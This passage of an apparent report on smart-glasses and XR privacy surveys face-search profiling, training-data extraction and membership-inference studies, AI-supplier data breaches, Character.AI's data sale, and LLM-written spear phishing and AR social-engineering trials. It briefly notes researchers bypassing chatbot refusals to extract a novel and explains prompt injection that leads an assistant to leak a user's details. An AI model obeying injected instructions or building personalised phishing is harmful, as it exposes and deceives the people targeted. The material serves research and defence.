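People know that a raised phone may be filming them, but the CNIL compendium notes that glasses give no such cue. Some data protection authorities doubt that the recording light makes up for this, because nobody has comprehensively tested in the field whether people notice it. Name Tag might not have turned the light on at all, because it was to work through the assistant, which leaves the light off on most of Meta's glasses. Kimery (2026) also criticises this gap in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can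 use camera*.

The automatic profile is probably the biggest change, and it would be just as big on a phone. Someone who searches by hand picks a target first. Software that searches every face in view can profile everyone in a train carriage, and the user can then choose a target by employer or age. The same profiles could be used in the deception experiments described later.

Ambrose (2026), writing for ITIF in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues that governments should punish misuse under existing laws and pass a general federal privacy law, without rules aimed at particular technologies. I-XRAY partly supports that view, since a ban on smart glasses would leave the face search engine and the address site unchanged. But restricting glasses can still be sensible where the worry is secret filming. A court officer can see a phone pointed at a witness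 but can't easily tell whether a juror's glasses have a camera in them. New York has banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts, and Kimery (2026), in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*, reports that bans and investigations are spreading.

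## What a generative model keeps of its training data: extraction experiments

I-XRAY didn't need anyone's training data because the facts it used were already on the web. If a company trains a generative model on a photograph that isn't on the web, such as one a wearer took of her kitchen table, the photograph might also leak from the model.

In training, a generative model mostly learns patterns that many examples share, such as what a kitchen usually looks like. But it can also store something close to a copy of a particular example, which researchers call memorisation. Repeated examples are the most likely to be memorised, because each repetition pushes the model's parameters in the same direction. Unusual examples, such as a handwritten note on somebody's fridge, are also at risk because little else in the training set helps the model to predict them.

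Researchers test for memorisation in two main ways. In extraction, they try to make the model reproduce a training example. A stranger who succeeds obtains the kitchen photograph. In membership inference, they already have the example and test whether it was in the training set. A stranger who succeeds at this learns only that the company trained on the photograph. That can still do harm if the training set came from a particular group, such as the patients of a memory clinic, because being in the set reveals the diagnosis.

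### Copies from an image generator

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried to extract training images from large image generators, mainly Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on 160 million captioned images.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a caption. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture, even with the same caption. So if many attempts with one caption produce almost the same picture, the model is probably reproducing one it has memorised.

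The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most repeated pictures in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Their software flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. It compared the pictures tile by tile, because plain grey backgrounds had made unrelated pictures look alike. The researchers then checked the flagged pictures against the training set and found 109 near-copies, 94 by a strict numerical measure and 15 by eye.

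The researchers also searched for the most unusual training pictures, and ran smaller versions of both searches on Imagen, a Google model that was not public.

| Training pictures targeted | Number targeted | Near-copies recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, most repeated | 350,000 | 94 |
| Stable Diffusion, most unusual | 10,000 | 0 |
| Imagen, most repeated | 1,000 | 23 |
| Imagen, most unusual | 500 | 3 |

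Even among the images that Stable Diffusion was most likely to memorise, the search recovered only about one in 3,700. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, and 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

The three unusual pictures extracted from Imagen matter more to a headset or glasses wearer than the 94 from Stable Diffusion, because each of the three appeared in the training set only once, as her kitchen photograph would. Nasr and colleagues attribute Imagen's worse result to its larger size, longer training and smaller training set. The table exaggerates the gap on repeated pictures, since Imagen's 1,000 were the most repeated of all.

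The researchers had a big advantage because they knew the captions. A stranger who wanted the kitchen photograph would have to guess the words a labeller had attached to it. On the other hand, the researchers' count leaves out images that only capture a person's likeness. Stable Diffusion could draw a recognisable Barack Obama without copying any one photograph, and a model that could do the same for a private person might harm her without having memorised any picture.

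Models trained on smaller sets leaked far more. The team trained 16 small models, each on half of a standard collection of tiny pictures, and recovered 1,280 pictures, or 2.5% of the collection. Models that produced better pictures also leaked more. As picture quality improved during training, the share of training pictures that membership inference could detect at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

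Later image generators have the same problem. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses a set of ten pictures that version 6 of Midjourney, a commercial generator, appears to have memorised.

### Novels from chatbots

In the standard extraction test for text, a language model is given 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training passage, and the test succeeds if the model produces the next 50 exactly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books. In the summer of 2025 they gave four commercial models the opening sentence or two of a book and then repeatedly asked them to continue.

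Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. After researchers bypassed the refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, having produced 4.0%.

A capable model will repeat almost any text in its prompt, whether or not the text was in its training set. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues that extraction claims need a comparison with text from outside the training set. This objection barely affects the Harry Potter result, because a model cannot produce most of a novel by copying a two-sentence prompt.

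Most of the attempts, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The researchers had mainly chosen books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised by another model. A famous novel probably appears many times on the web, whole or in quotation, while a wearer's request for a reminder about a biopsy appears once. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that commercial safeguards don't reliably hold back heavily memorised text, but weak evidence about whether single remarks can be extracted.

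Wearers who speak small languages may be somewhat more exposed to data extraction than others. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models memorised more from languages with little training text than from similar languages with a lot of it.

### Detecting a training example without recovering it

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked how well membership inference could work on language models if computing power were unlimited. They trained more than 4,000 reference models on different random halves of the same collections of web text. For any passage, they could then compare the models trained on it with those that were not, and judge which group the target model more closely resembled.

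The usual score for such a test is the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training example above a random example the model wasn't trained on. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. With ordinary training, which goes through the data once, the AUC never reached 0.7. Repetition again helped the attacker, as one model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the data.

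Of the 1,000 passages that the test flagged most strongly, 713 were training examples. Guessing would have found about 500, because half of all the candidates were training examples. The researchers could not practically extract any of the 713, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can evidently behave slightly differently on a training passage even when nobody can practically extract it. These models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, so the AUC for today's largest models could be different.

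An attacker outside the laboratory can't count on half the candidates being in the training set. Suppose a test catches 5% of true members and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A fraudster runs it on recordings of a million people, of whom one in 1,000 was in a clinic's training set. The test flags 50 of the 1,000 patients and 999 of the 999,000 other people. Only about 5% of the 1,049 people flagged were patients, so a message that mentioned the clinic would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

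If half of the million were patients, the same test would flag 25,000 patients and 500 others, so 98% of its flags would be right. Membership inference is therefore more useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect that a company trained on their recordings than to a stranger searching a large group for people whose recordings were used.

### Voices, video and robot movements

Results are stronger for fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a small, specialized dataset. In *Hearing the Whispers* (2026), Cai, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three voice generators on recordings of British and other English speakers. A generator imitates a voice better if it has trained on it. To test whether a person's voice was in the training set, they therefore gave the generator three clips of that person, had it speak the same words in the same voice, and measured how closely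 the result matched.

The AUC for detecting whether a person's speech was in the training set was at least 0.84 for every model and collection, and almost 1 for the best combinations. In one setting, the test caught 85% of the speakers in the training set with 1% false alarms. Detecting a particular recording was harder, and the test caught 28%. The attacker doesn't need to know which recordings the developer used, so public clips of somebody's voice might be enough. But each collection supplied only 50 speakers for the test, which is weak evidence about false alarms in a large population. Meta trains speech recognition on glasses wearers' voices, but speech recognition uses a different kind of model from those tested.

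*VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC between 0.78 and 0.97 for a test of whether a video was in a video generator's training data. The test needs only the video and the ability to send requests to the model. The figures may be too high because the training videos came from one of two public collections and the outside videos from a third, so the test may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. Hayes and colleagues criticise text studies for a similar flaw.

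An assistant on smart glasses is closer to a model that answers questions about video than to one that generates video. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) tested question-answering models and reported an AUC in the high 0.6s after accounting for differences in the videos' length and movement.

The models most similar to one trained on headset data are probably those that control robots. They take camera images and an instruction and produce movements, so their training examples combine a view of the scene with a record of motion. The gaze-guided robot model described earlier did the same. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on half of a set of demonstrations, then tried to distinguish that half from the other.

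The attacks succeeded almost perfectly. Showing one model the pictures from a whole demonstration and measuring how smoothly it moved in response gave an average AUC of 0.999. Comparing the model's movement with the recorded movement at a single moment gave 0.92. Peng and colleagues point out that developers often make many training passes over small datasets, and that a sequence offers many chances to pick up a weak signal. Both would be true of a model fine-tuned on movement recordings from a few dozen headset users. The attacker must already have the demonstration, and nobody in this experiment recovered one from the model.

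### The missing test on XR data

There seems to be no published extraction or membership inference experiment on a generative model trained on recordings of headset users' body movement, gaze or first-person video. The risk for XR data therefore has to be extrapolated from other experiments, and the closest ones, on people's own sensor data, have mixed results.

Seyedi, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Eye-tracking Using Deep Learning*, attacked a model that estimates gaze from video of the face, using recordings of 493 people. With full access to the model and a third of its training recordings, they could tell whether a recording was in the training set 79% of the time. But when given a different recording of someone whose face was in the training set, the attack got only 12 of 21 right, which is about chance. The model seems to have kept traces of particular recordings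 but not of faces, whereas with the voice generators, people were easier to detect than recordings. However, 21 is a small sample, and this model only outputs a point on a screen, a task that hardly requires storing faces.

Models that recognise activities from wearable sensors do worse at protecting their training data, though they only classify movements and generate nothing. *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (2024) studies a setup in which each device trains on its owner's data and sends back only the updated model. The study uses that model to pick out the owner's data from a mixture. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, reports accuracy of up to 92% for this kind of attack.

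*Secrets Everywhere* (2026) is more worrying because it concerns the extraction of behavioural data. It found that models that predict where people will go next memorise parts of individual users' location patterns, and that these parts are easy to extract.

Developers already train generative models on human movement. *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation* (2025) describes a model whose developers kept only the movement from internet videos and state that they used no personally identifiable information. The Beat Saber study makes it hard to accept as a general rule that movement alone does not identify people, although recognition fell sharply when people changed activity.

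XR data probably leaks more than web pictures do. XR datasets are often small, so developers may train on them many times, and in the image experiments a small dataset leaked a far larger share of its pictures than a large one. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes recovering pictures from image generators that users had fine-tuned on a few images and posted online. One wearer also contributes hours of recordings of the same body, voice and rooms, so the data repeats details about that person even if no recording is duplicated.

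Other features of the data would protect the person recorded. A question to a popular assistant is one of an enormous number of training examples, and the model may train on it only once. A movement recording usually has no caption that an attacker could use as a prompt to extract it, and an attacker who did extract one would still have to identify the person. Filters may also blur faces before training, though reviewers in Nairobi reported that Meta's filters sometimes failed.

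On this evidence, the wearer most at risk is probably a tester of a small company's product whose recordings make up a noticeable share of its training set. The woman who once asked about a parking sign is at much less risk from the model. Abdrabou and colleagues rate training data leakage from systems that combine gaze with generative AI as a high risk, but they did not test it.

### When the assistant has the facts in front of it

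An assistant can reveal private facts that were never in its training set. Suppose the wearer's log describes the pill boxes on her kitchen table. If somebody picks up her unlocked phone and asks what medicine she takes, the assistant looks in the log and answers correctly. This involves no memorisation, and the answer would be the same if the company had never trained on her requests.

An attacker may not need the phone to get information about the wearer. In prompt injection, which Abdrabou and colleagues list separately from leaks of training data, an attacker writes instructions into material the assistant will read, such as a web page the wearer asks it to summarise. If the assistant follows them, it may pass on information it has about her.

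Recordings also reveal personal information when no assistant is involved. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) tested what first-person video shows about the person wearing the camera, who is mostly out of the picture. Existing models that the researchers had not trained for this task inferred the wearer's gender correctly in up to 73% of cases. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) tests whether signals from a gaze-tracking system reveal people's identities. It deliberately uses 36 people whose data was not used to train the gaze model, so anything an attacker learns about them comes from the live signal.

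The log is far more useful than the model to somebody planning to deceive one person, because it is accurate, already attached to her account, and readable with one question instead of 230,000 attempts. But the attacker needs access to her account, her device or the company's servers, whereas anyone who can use a public model can try to extract what it has memorised.

If the wearer clears her log, the assistant can no longer look up the pill boxes, but a model that has already trained on the description does not change. Engineers can limit what a model retains by training it with differential privacy, or they can try to remove an example afterwards. The wearer can do neither herself, so she depends on the company to take one of these steps or retire the model. European regulators have to decide when the model itself counts as personal data.

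## When recordings collected for AI are stolen or sold

Extracting a training example from a model is hard, and an attacker may get only a fragment. But a thief who breaks into the company that holds the training set gets the original recordings, often with names and addresses. A company that runs out of money can also sell its users' data along with the rest of the business.

AI companies often use suppliers to collect and label data, as Meta did with the contractors in Nairobi who viewed wearers' footage. In March 2026, hackers breached another supplier, Mercor.

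### How hackers got into Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce data that improves AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor uses AI to interview applicants, so it can end up with recordings of their faces and voices. No report suggests that it handled footage from Meta's glasses.

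The hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had hidden malicious code in it. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that LiteLLM's developers found signs that somebody had taken over an account on PyPI, the public site that distributes Python software, and used it to publish the altered versions. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* traces the attack to an earlier compromise of a tool called Trivy that exposed access tokens.

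The altered library collected passwords and access keys from every system that installed it. It stayed available for only hours after its discovery, but developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people it recruits, Mercor wrote that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

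A developer might well use LiteLLM to connect a headset app to a language model so that a character in the app can hold a conversation. The same attack would have worked on that developer, no matter how well the headset's maker had protected the sensors.

### What the hackers took

Mercor confirmed the breach at the start of April and finished its investigation in June. Mercor (2026) stated then that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, as it calls its recruits, had sensitive information affected, but gave no number. Each affected person got a letter naming the types of data stolen, but the copy on the Massachusetts government's website leaves those types blank. Mercor has therefore not publicly confirmed that the hackers took voices, faces or identity documents.

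The larger claims come from the extortion gang Lapsus$, which said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Its published samples included what looked like internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. The figure is uncertain because Smalley reported the claim as hundreds of gigabytes, and the gang has reason to exaggerate. Nobody has explained how Lapsus$ got data from a break-in that began with TeamPCP, although security researchers believe the two have started to work together.

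The claimed size of four terabytes limits how much video the hackers could have taken. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so four terabytes would hold 4,000 hours, or 12,000 interviews of 20 minutes each. Even if the hackers took only video, they could have recordings of only about one in 400 of the five million experts. Text takes far less space, and four terabytes would allow 800 kilobytes per person, more than enough for a name, an address and a work history.

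The longest lists of stolen data come from people suing Mercor and from their lawyers. By 23 April the company faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. A complaint that the law firm Hausfeld filed on 21 April lists recorded interviews, facial biometric data, background checks, bank details and screenshots from monitoring software on contractors' own devices (*Mercor Data Breach*). ClaimsHero, a site looking for clients to bring claims, also lists government IDs and voice recordings. Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

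Some interview videos were probably stolen, since Mercor confirmed a download and Lapsus$ showed two videos. It is unclear whether thousands more were taken. The evidence that facial biometric data was stolen is weaker, because it comes only from the lawsuits. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported a class action covering more than 40,000 people. That number would be compatible with Mercor's "limited subset", because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

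The plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of training AI models on recorded interviews without adequately telling the people in them, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor denies the allegations. If a court agreed with the plaintiffs, the case would show that a company trained AI on recordings of people and then lost data to thieves, but not that any data leaked through a model.

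Mercor's files may also have revealed how its customers train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating. Meta later said that it had ended the relationship, while Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". These statements conflict unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Customers could leave Mercor, but applicants had no way to get back the interviews in the stolen files.

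### Assistant logs, driving licences and headset data

A better-documented theft of assistant data happened in 2026, though it did not involve glasses. Hackers used stolen internal credentials to break into customer accounts at Fireworks AI, a startup that helps developers run open AI models. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* reports that Uber notified at least 7,870 people in three American states. Notion, which makes note-taking software, said the breach had also exposed some of its customers' data, including transcripts of their conversations with AI.

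Those transcripts are the closest documented equivalent to a stolen smart-glasses log. Some of the people who wrote them had probably never heard of Fireworks. Users of an XR app would be in the same position if its developer sent their questions to an outside model.

Hackers have also stolen identity documents. According to Techdirt's *data breach* coverage, a site was offering 153 million scans of driving licences in September 2026, after hackers had spent more than a year watching every ID that a verification company scanned. The site added another 400,000 records on the day the breach became public. The single still photograph on a licence is much less useful for imitating somebody than a video of them talking.

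As of December 2026, there is no confirmed theft of gaze or movement data from a headset maker or XR app. GAZEploit was a research attack with no known victims, and the Beat Saber recordings were public before anyone studied them.

This is partly good news, because Apple and Meta can't lose eye images that never reach their servers. But thieves also have little reason to steal head movements when they can download more than four million recordings. Gangs that steal for ransom or fraud get more from bank details.

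A theft of movement data might also go unreported, because the company that lost it might conclude that it had nothing to report. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General publishes the breach notices that companies send it, with the types of data involved. On one page of its list, four of the 50 notices mention biometric data, in breaches that affected 34,682 residents. Three of the four come from companies with similar names and almost identical lists of stolen data, so they may describe one incident. The list doesn't specify whether the biometric data was fingerprints, faces or something else, and no category on the page is for gaze or movement.

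### Why a stolen voice is harder to replace than a stolen password

People can quickly change a leaked password, which makes the old one useless. Mercor responded to its breach by regularly replacing the passwords and keys to its systems, but it cannot replace an applicant's face.

How long the damage lasts depends on the form of the stolen data. If thieves steal only faceprints, the company can switch to a different neural network, which will produce a different faceprint for each face, and the stolen ones will no longer match anything in its system. If they steal the video, they can make new faceprints with any software, including software that doesn't exist yet. The same is true of voice recordings and head-movement data. Deleting raw recordings early therefore does more good than encrypting the numbers made from them, although it doesn't help with movement data, where the numbers are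 the recording.

Biometric data can also link a person's accounts. Using a different password on every site keeps one leak from exposing the other accounts, but the person's face and voice are the same on all of them. A thief with an interview video that names the person could search the web for the same face, as I-XRAY did, and find their dating profile under a nickname. Movement data links accounts less reliably unless the person does much the same thing on both.

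The third difference is that a thief can use stolen recordings to imitate someone, for example by calling her mother in her voice, which a stolen password doesn't allow. Voice generators can copy a speaker from a few clips, and a recorded job interview contains minutes of clear speech with the face in view. A stolen identity document would add a date of birth and an address.

In the spring, Biometric Update quoted a prediction that social engineering attacks based on the Mercor data would "undoubtedly happen" in "the coming weeks and months". At the end of June, Mercor reported no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud. This is only moderately reassuring, because Mercor has an interest in reporting no fraud and would rarely hear about a fake phone call. Someone who received such a call would have no way to tell which recording the caller had used. Mercor's report also came early.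 After the Cl0p gang stole data through the file transfer tool MOVEit in 2023, extortion attempts continued for months.

In the Mercor and Fireworks cases, criminals are known to have used stolen credentials, which can be replaced, to get into LiteLLM and Uber's account at Fireworks. Lapsus$ also published samples to put pressure on a company. Nobody has documented a cloned voice, a fake video or a linked account that came from either theft, and Uber says it has found no misuse of its drivers' data.

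The value of a stolen voice recording also depends on who accepts a voice as proof of identity. If a bank stops letting customers log in by voice, the recording can't be used to log in there. Relatives are harder to protect because people will keep trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and the recording may be used to fool them for as long as the speaker sounds roughly the same.

Mercor offered the people affected two years of free credit monitoring, which alerts them when something changes on their credit file. Its letter also explained how to freeze a credit file, which makes it harder for anyone else to borrow in their name. These measures are sensible protection against a thief with a Social Security number, but they do not stop anyone from imitating a person's voice, which will still be recognisable after the two years end.

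### Character.AI and the sale of users' chats

Recordings can also change hands legally, for example when a company goes bankrupt. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

Character.AI did not make headsets, but its stored chats resemble the log of an assistant on smart glasses. The chats are probably more intimate, because people tell a companion chatbot about things like their marriages, while they ask an assistant about things like parking signs.

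American bankruptcy law lets a company sell its assets, including customer data, if a judge approves. If the company has promised customers that it won't pass their personal information to outsiders, either the sale must be consistent with that promise or the judge must approve it after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed. This requirement doesn't apply if the company's privacy policy always allowed a transfer to a buyer, as many policies do.

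Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of user chats, TechSpot reported in November in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The auction went ahead, and in early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for accounts and data of people under 18.

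The exception is a real concession, but it can protect only minors the company knows are minors. If a 15-year-old gave a false date of birth and Character.AI never identified them as a child, their data would go to the new owner along with the adults' data.

| | Theft from Mercor | Sale of Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the data | Hackers, and anyone they pass it to | The winning bidder, if the judge approves |
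| When people learn of it | First email within about two weeks; types of data after nearly three months | About seven weeks before the auction result, if they saw the news |
| What they can do | Freeze their credit, accept monitoring, sue | Delete their account before the transfer, or hope that the objection succeeds |

The sale looks much safer for users than the theft. The buyer answers to regulators and has a business to lose, so it is unlikely to use cloned voices to deceive users' families. Public officials could also argue on users' behalf before the data changed hands, which no one could do for Mercor's experts.

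A company that buys the chats can use them openly for years, within whatever limits the court and the privacy policy set. It can use them to improve a model or choose advertisements, which users may dislike and a thief would not bother to do. Users who typed their secrets to the original company did not choose the buyer. The transfer may also leave the chats on both companies' systems for a while, which gives thieves another place to steal them from.

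XR startups are likely to go through the same process, because some will fail and may have little left to sell besides their recordings. A wearer with an account could at least delete it before the sale. Bystanders in the recordings have no account, so the company would not have contact details to warn them of a sale or theft.

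## From personal data to personalised deception: phishing and augmented-reality experiments

A thief who has someone's recordings, or a log of what she has asked her glasses, can use them for spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person and built around details of her life. Spear phishing used to be slow because someone had to research each victim and write each message, but language models can now do both. Since 2024, researchers have measured how many people click on links in the resulting messages, and a group in Wuhan, China, has tested a face-to-face version in which augmented-reality glasses suggest what to say to the other person.

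The emails in these experiments used facts from public web pages, social media or the participants themselves, not recordings from a headset or glasses. The experiments therefore measure how much ordinary personal details help a deceiver, which gives a baseline for asking whether XR data would help more.

### The 2024 trial: 12% and 54%

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. They recruited the volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Each volunteer stated a university and a field of work. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say that they would record clicks.

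The volunteers were randomly divided into four groups of about 25. In the group that got an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on the link. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by an AI system, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same rates.

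The AI system searched the web for each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile that a language model used to write the email. The profile was accurate and useful for 88% of people, contained little information for 8%, and described the wrong person for 4%.

Much of the gap between 12% and 54% may come from the quality of the offer rather than the use of personal details. The human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, which used a well-known university's name and invited students of any subject to apply for research work that sounded paid. They knew only that the recipients were students or researchers, yet they did as well as a system that had looked up every recipient. The ordinary phishing email was an old spam message that the researchers had toned down until mail programs let it through.

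The AI system clearly made phishing emails cheaper to produce. Researching and writing one email by hand took the team about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about four cents.

The groups were also small. With 25 people, a measured rate of 54% could plausibly reflect a true rate of about 35% to 73%. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of those who didn't click may never have seen the email.

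### The trial with 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much bigger trial on the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Given only a person's email address, their software ran a web search, read the first five results, summarised what it found about the person, invented a plausible sender such as a conference organiser, and wrote an email. It used small, freely available models on the researchers' own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid leaving a trace with a commercial supplier. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents.

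The search found public information for 4,010 of the 7,741 addresses. The researchers sent AI-personalised emails to 3,310 of these people. A senior researcher wrote to another 100, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email. Everyone else, including all the staff without public information, got a generic email, either a fake password reset for the university's file-sharing service or an AI-written invitation to a staff survey.

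Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0% for AI-personalised emails, 24.2% for hand-written ones and 3.9% for generic ones, and conclude that personalisation nearly triples the click rate. That comparison is a little unfair because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who clicked less. Among staff with public information, generic emails got 32 clicks from 547 delivered, or 5.9%. The 10.0% is also slightly low because it divides by emails sent, while the other two figures divide by emails delivered. Dividing by emails delivered gives 10.4%. With both adjustments, AI personalisation a little less than doubled the click rate.

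| Trial | Message | Clicks per 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary phishing | 120 |
| | Same expert-written offer to all | 540 |
| | AI-personalised | 540 |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, to people without public information | 36 |
| | Generic, to people with public information | 59 |
| | AI-personalised | 104 |
| | Hand-written, personalised | 242 |

A thousand personalised emails cost at most $30 and bring an extra 45 clicks, so each extra click costs the attacker at most about 67 cents. Even this small increase matters because one careless employee can be enough to let an intruder into a network.

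The most surprising result concerns how much the software knew. The researchers split the people with public information into three equal groups by the length of their profiles. Combining the two generic emails gives a fair comparison for each group:

| Length of profile | Clicked on a generic email | Clicked on an AI-personalised email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Medium | 6.6% | 12.1% |
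| Long | 5.5% | 6.3% |

Personalisation hardly helped with the people the software had the most information about. Each generic figure rests on only ten or twelve clicks, so small differences in that column mean nothing. Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly. When given a few facts, the models repeated them, but when given many, they paraphrased and strayed from them, and the emails became vaguer. Another possible explanation is that people with long public profiles at a university are often senior academics, who get flattering invitations from strangers every week and may have learned to ignore them. The trial can't separate the two explanations.

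The hand-written emails made much better use of the same web pages, so stronger models would probably do better than the small ones in this trial. In a quick test, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

### Why the rates don't transfer

The same kind of attack got 540 clicks per 1,000 in Heiding's trial and 104 in Czybik's. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails that matched their interests. The university had warned Czybik's participants about a phishing exercise a week ahead and had trained many of them before, but it had also told its spam filter to let the researchers' emails through. That probably mattered less than it seems, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 attack emails when the researchers tested it.

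The wording of a phishing message can matter more than who receives it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 staff of a California hospital system over eight months. Only 1% to 2% of recipients fell for the dullest emails, but more than 30% fell for the most effective ones, although the population was the same. A click rate from one trial is therefore a poor guide to the next campaign. Comparing groups within a trial is more useful, provided the groups received messages of similar quality.

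Universities are also unusual in that an unexpected invitation from a stranger at another institution is a normal part of the job, whereas a nurse or a bank clerk might find it odd. Both personalised trials measured only clicks, not how many people would have gone on to type a password or send money.

### When a personal detail backfires

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked at what each additional detail about a target contributes to a phishing email. They asked 180 American workers for their name, employer, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. A language model then wrote eight phishing emails for each worker, two at each of four levels of detail. The workers knew that the emails were fake and said what they would do with each.

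Survey respondents said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the email included only the employer's name. The figure was 36.4% when the email added the worker's name and job title, and 36.3% when it also added their duties. With the coworker and the project, it rose to 43.0%, the only figure clearly different from the first. The absolute numbers mean little because they are survey answers, but the pattern suggests that knowing who a person works with helps a fraudster more than knowing what their job is.

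The workers explained that accurate details about their routine made an email convincing and inaccurate ones gave it away. One email asked a worker to bring lesson plans, and the worker replied, "I don't do lesson plans". Much of what a company could learn from XR sensors is inferred, and inferences about one person, such as the guesses at disability from Beat Saber recordings, are often wrong. A fraudster who relied on such a guess would usually give the target a reason for suspicion.

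Among workers who would not open the link, the share who would report the email also fell, from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. Deleting the email protects the worker, but the security team does not learn of the attack, and her colleagues may get the next one.

The results of *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) are more worrying. Its 70 participants, who did not know that the study concerned AI-written phishing, each rated five emails, two of them harmless. They found AI emails that drew on public social media data less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails, and slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones. Again, they were rating emails rather than dealing with them in a busy inbox.

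### SEAR: glasses that suggest what to say

*On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies deception in face-to-face conversation rather than by email. In its system, SEAR, glasses with a camera and microphone capture the other person's face, expression, gestures and words, along with the surroundings. A language model matches the face to a profile the researchers assembled from the person's public pages. A second program then suggests lines to the wearer in stages, from small talk to shared interests to building trust. In one published example, the wearer asks a student about a basketball tournament in which his team came third, and then what other sports he enjoys.

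Sixty people aged 23 to 62 took turns as attacker and target. Each had one conversation without technology, one with the glasses and language model, and one with the full system, for a total of 180 conversations. Afterwards, they answered a questionnaire.

After conversations that used the full system, 56 of the 60 participants (93.3%) said they would definitely or probably open a photo link from the person they had talked to. The same share would add the person on a social app, 91.7% would open a text message, and 85% would answer a phone call.

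These numbers are much weaker evidence than they look, because participants only predicted their own behaviour. Nobody sent them a link or called them. The question was "Will you click and open shared photo links from the person?" *SEAR* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the paper that released the data, mislabels the answers as "phishing link clicks". It also isn't obvious that opening a photograph from somebody after a pleasant chat is a mistake.

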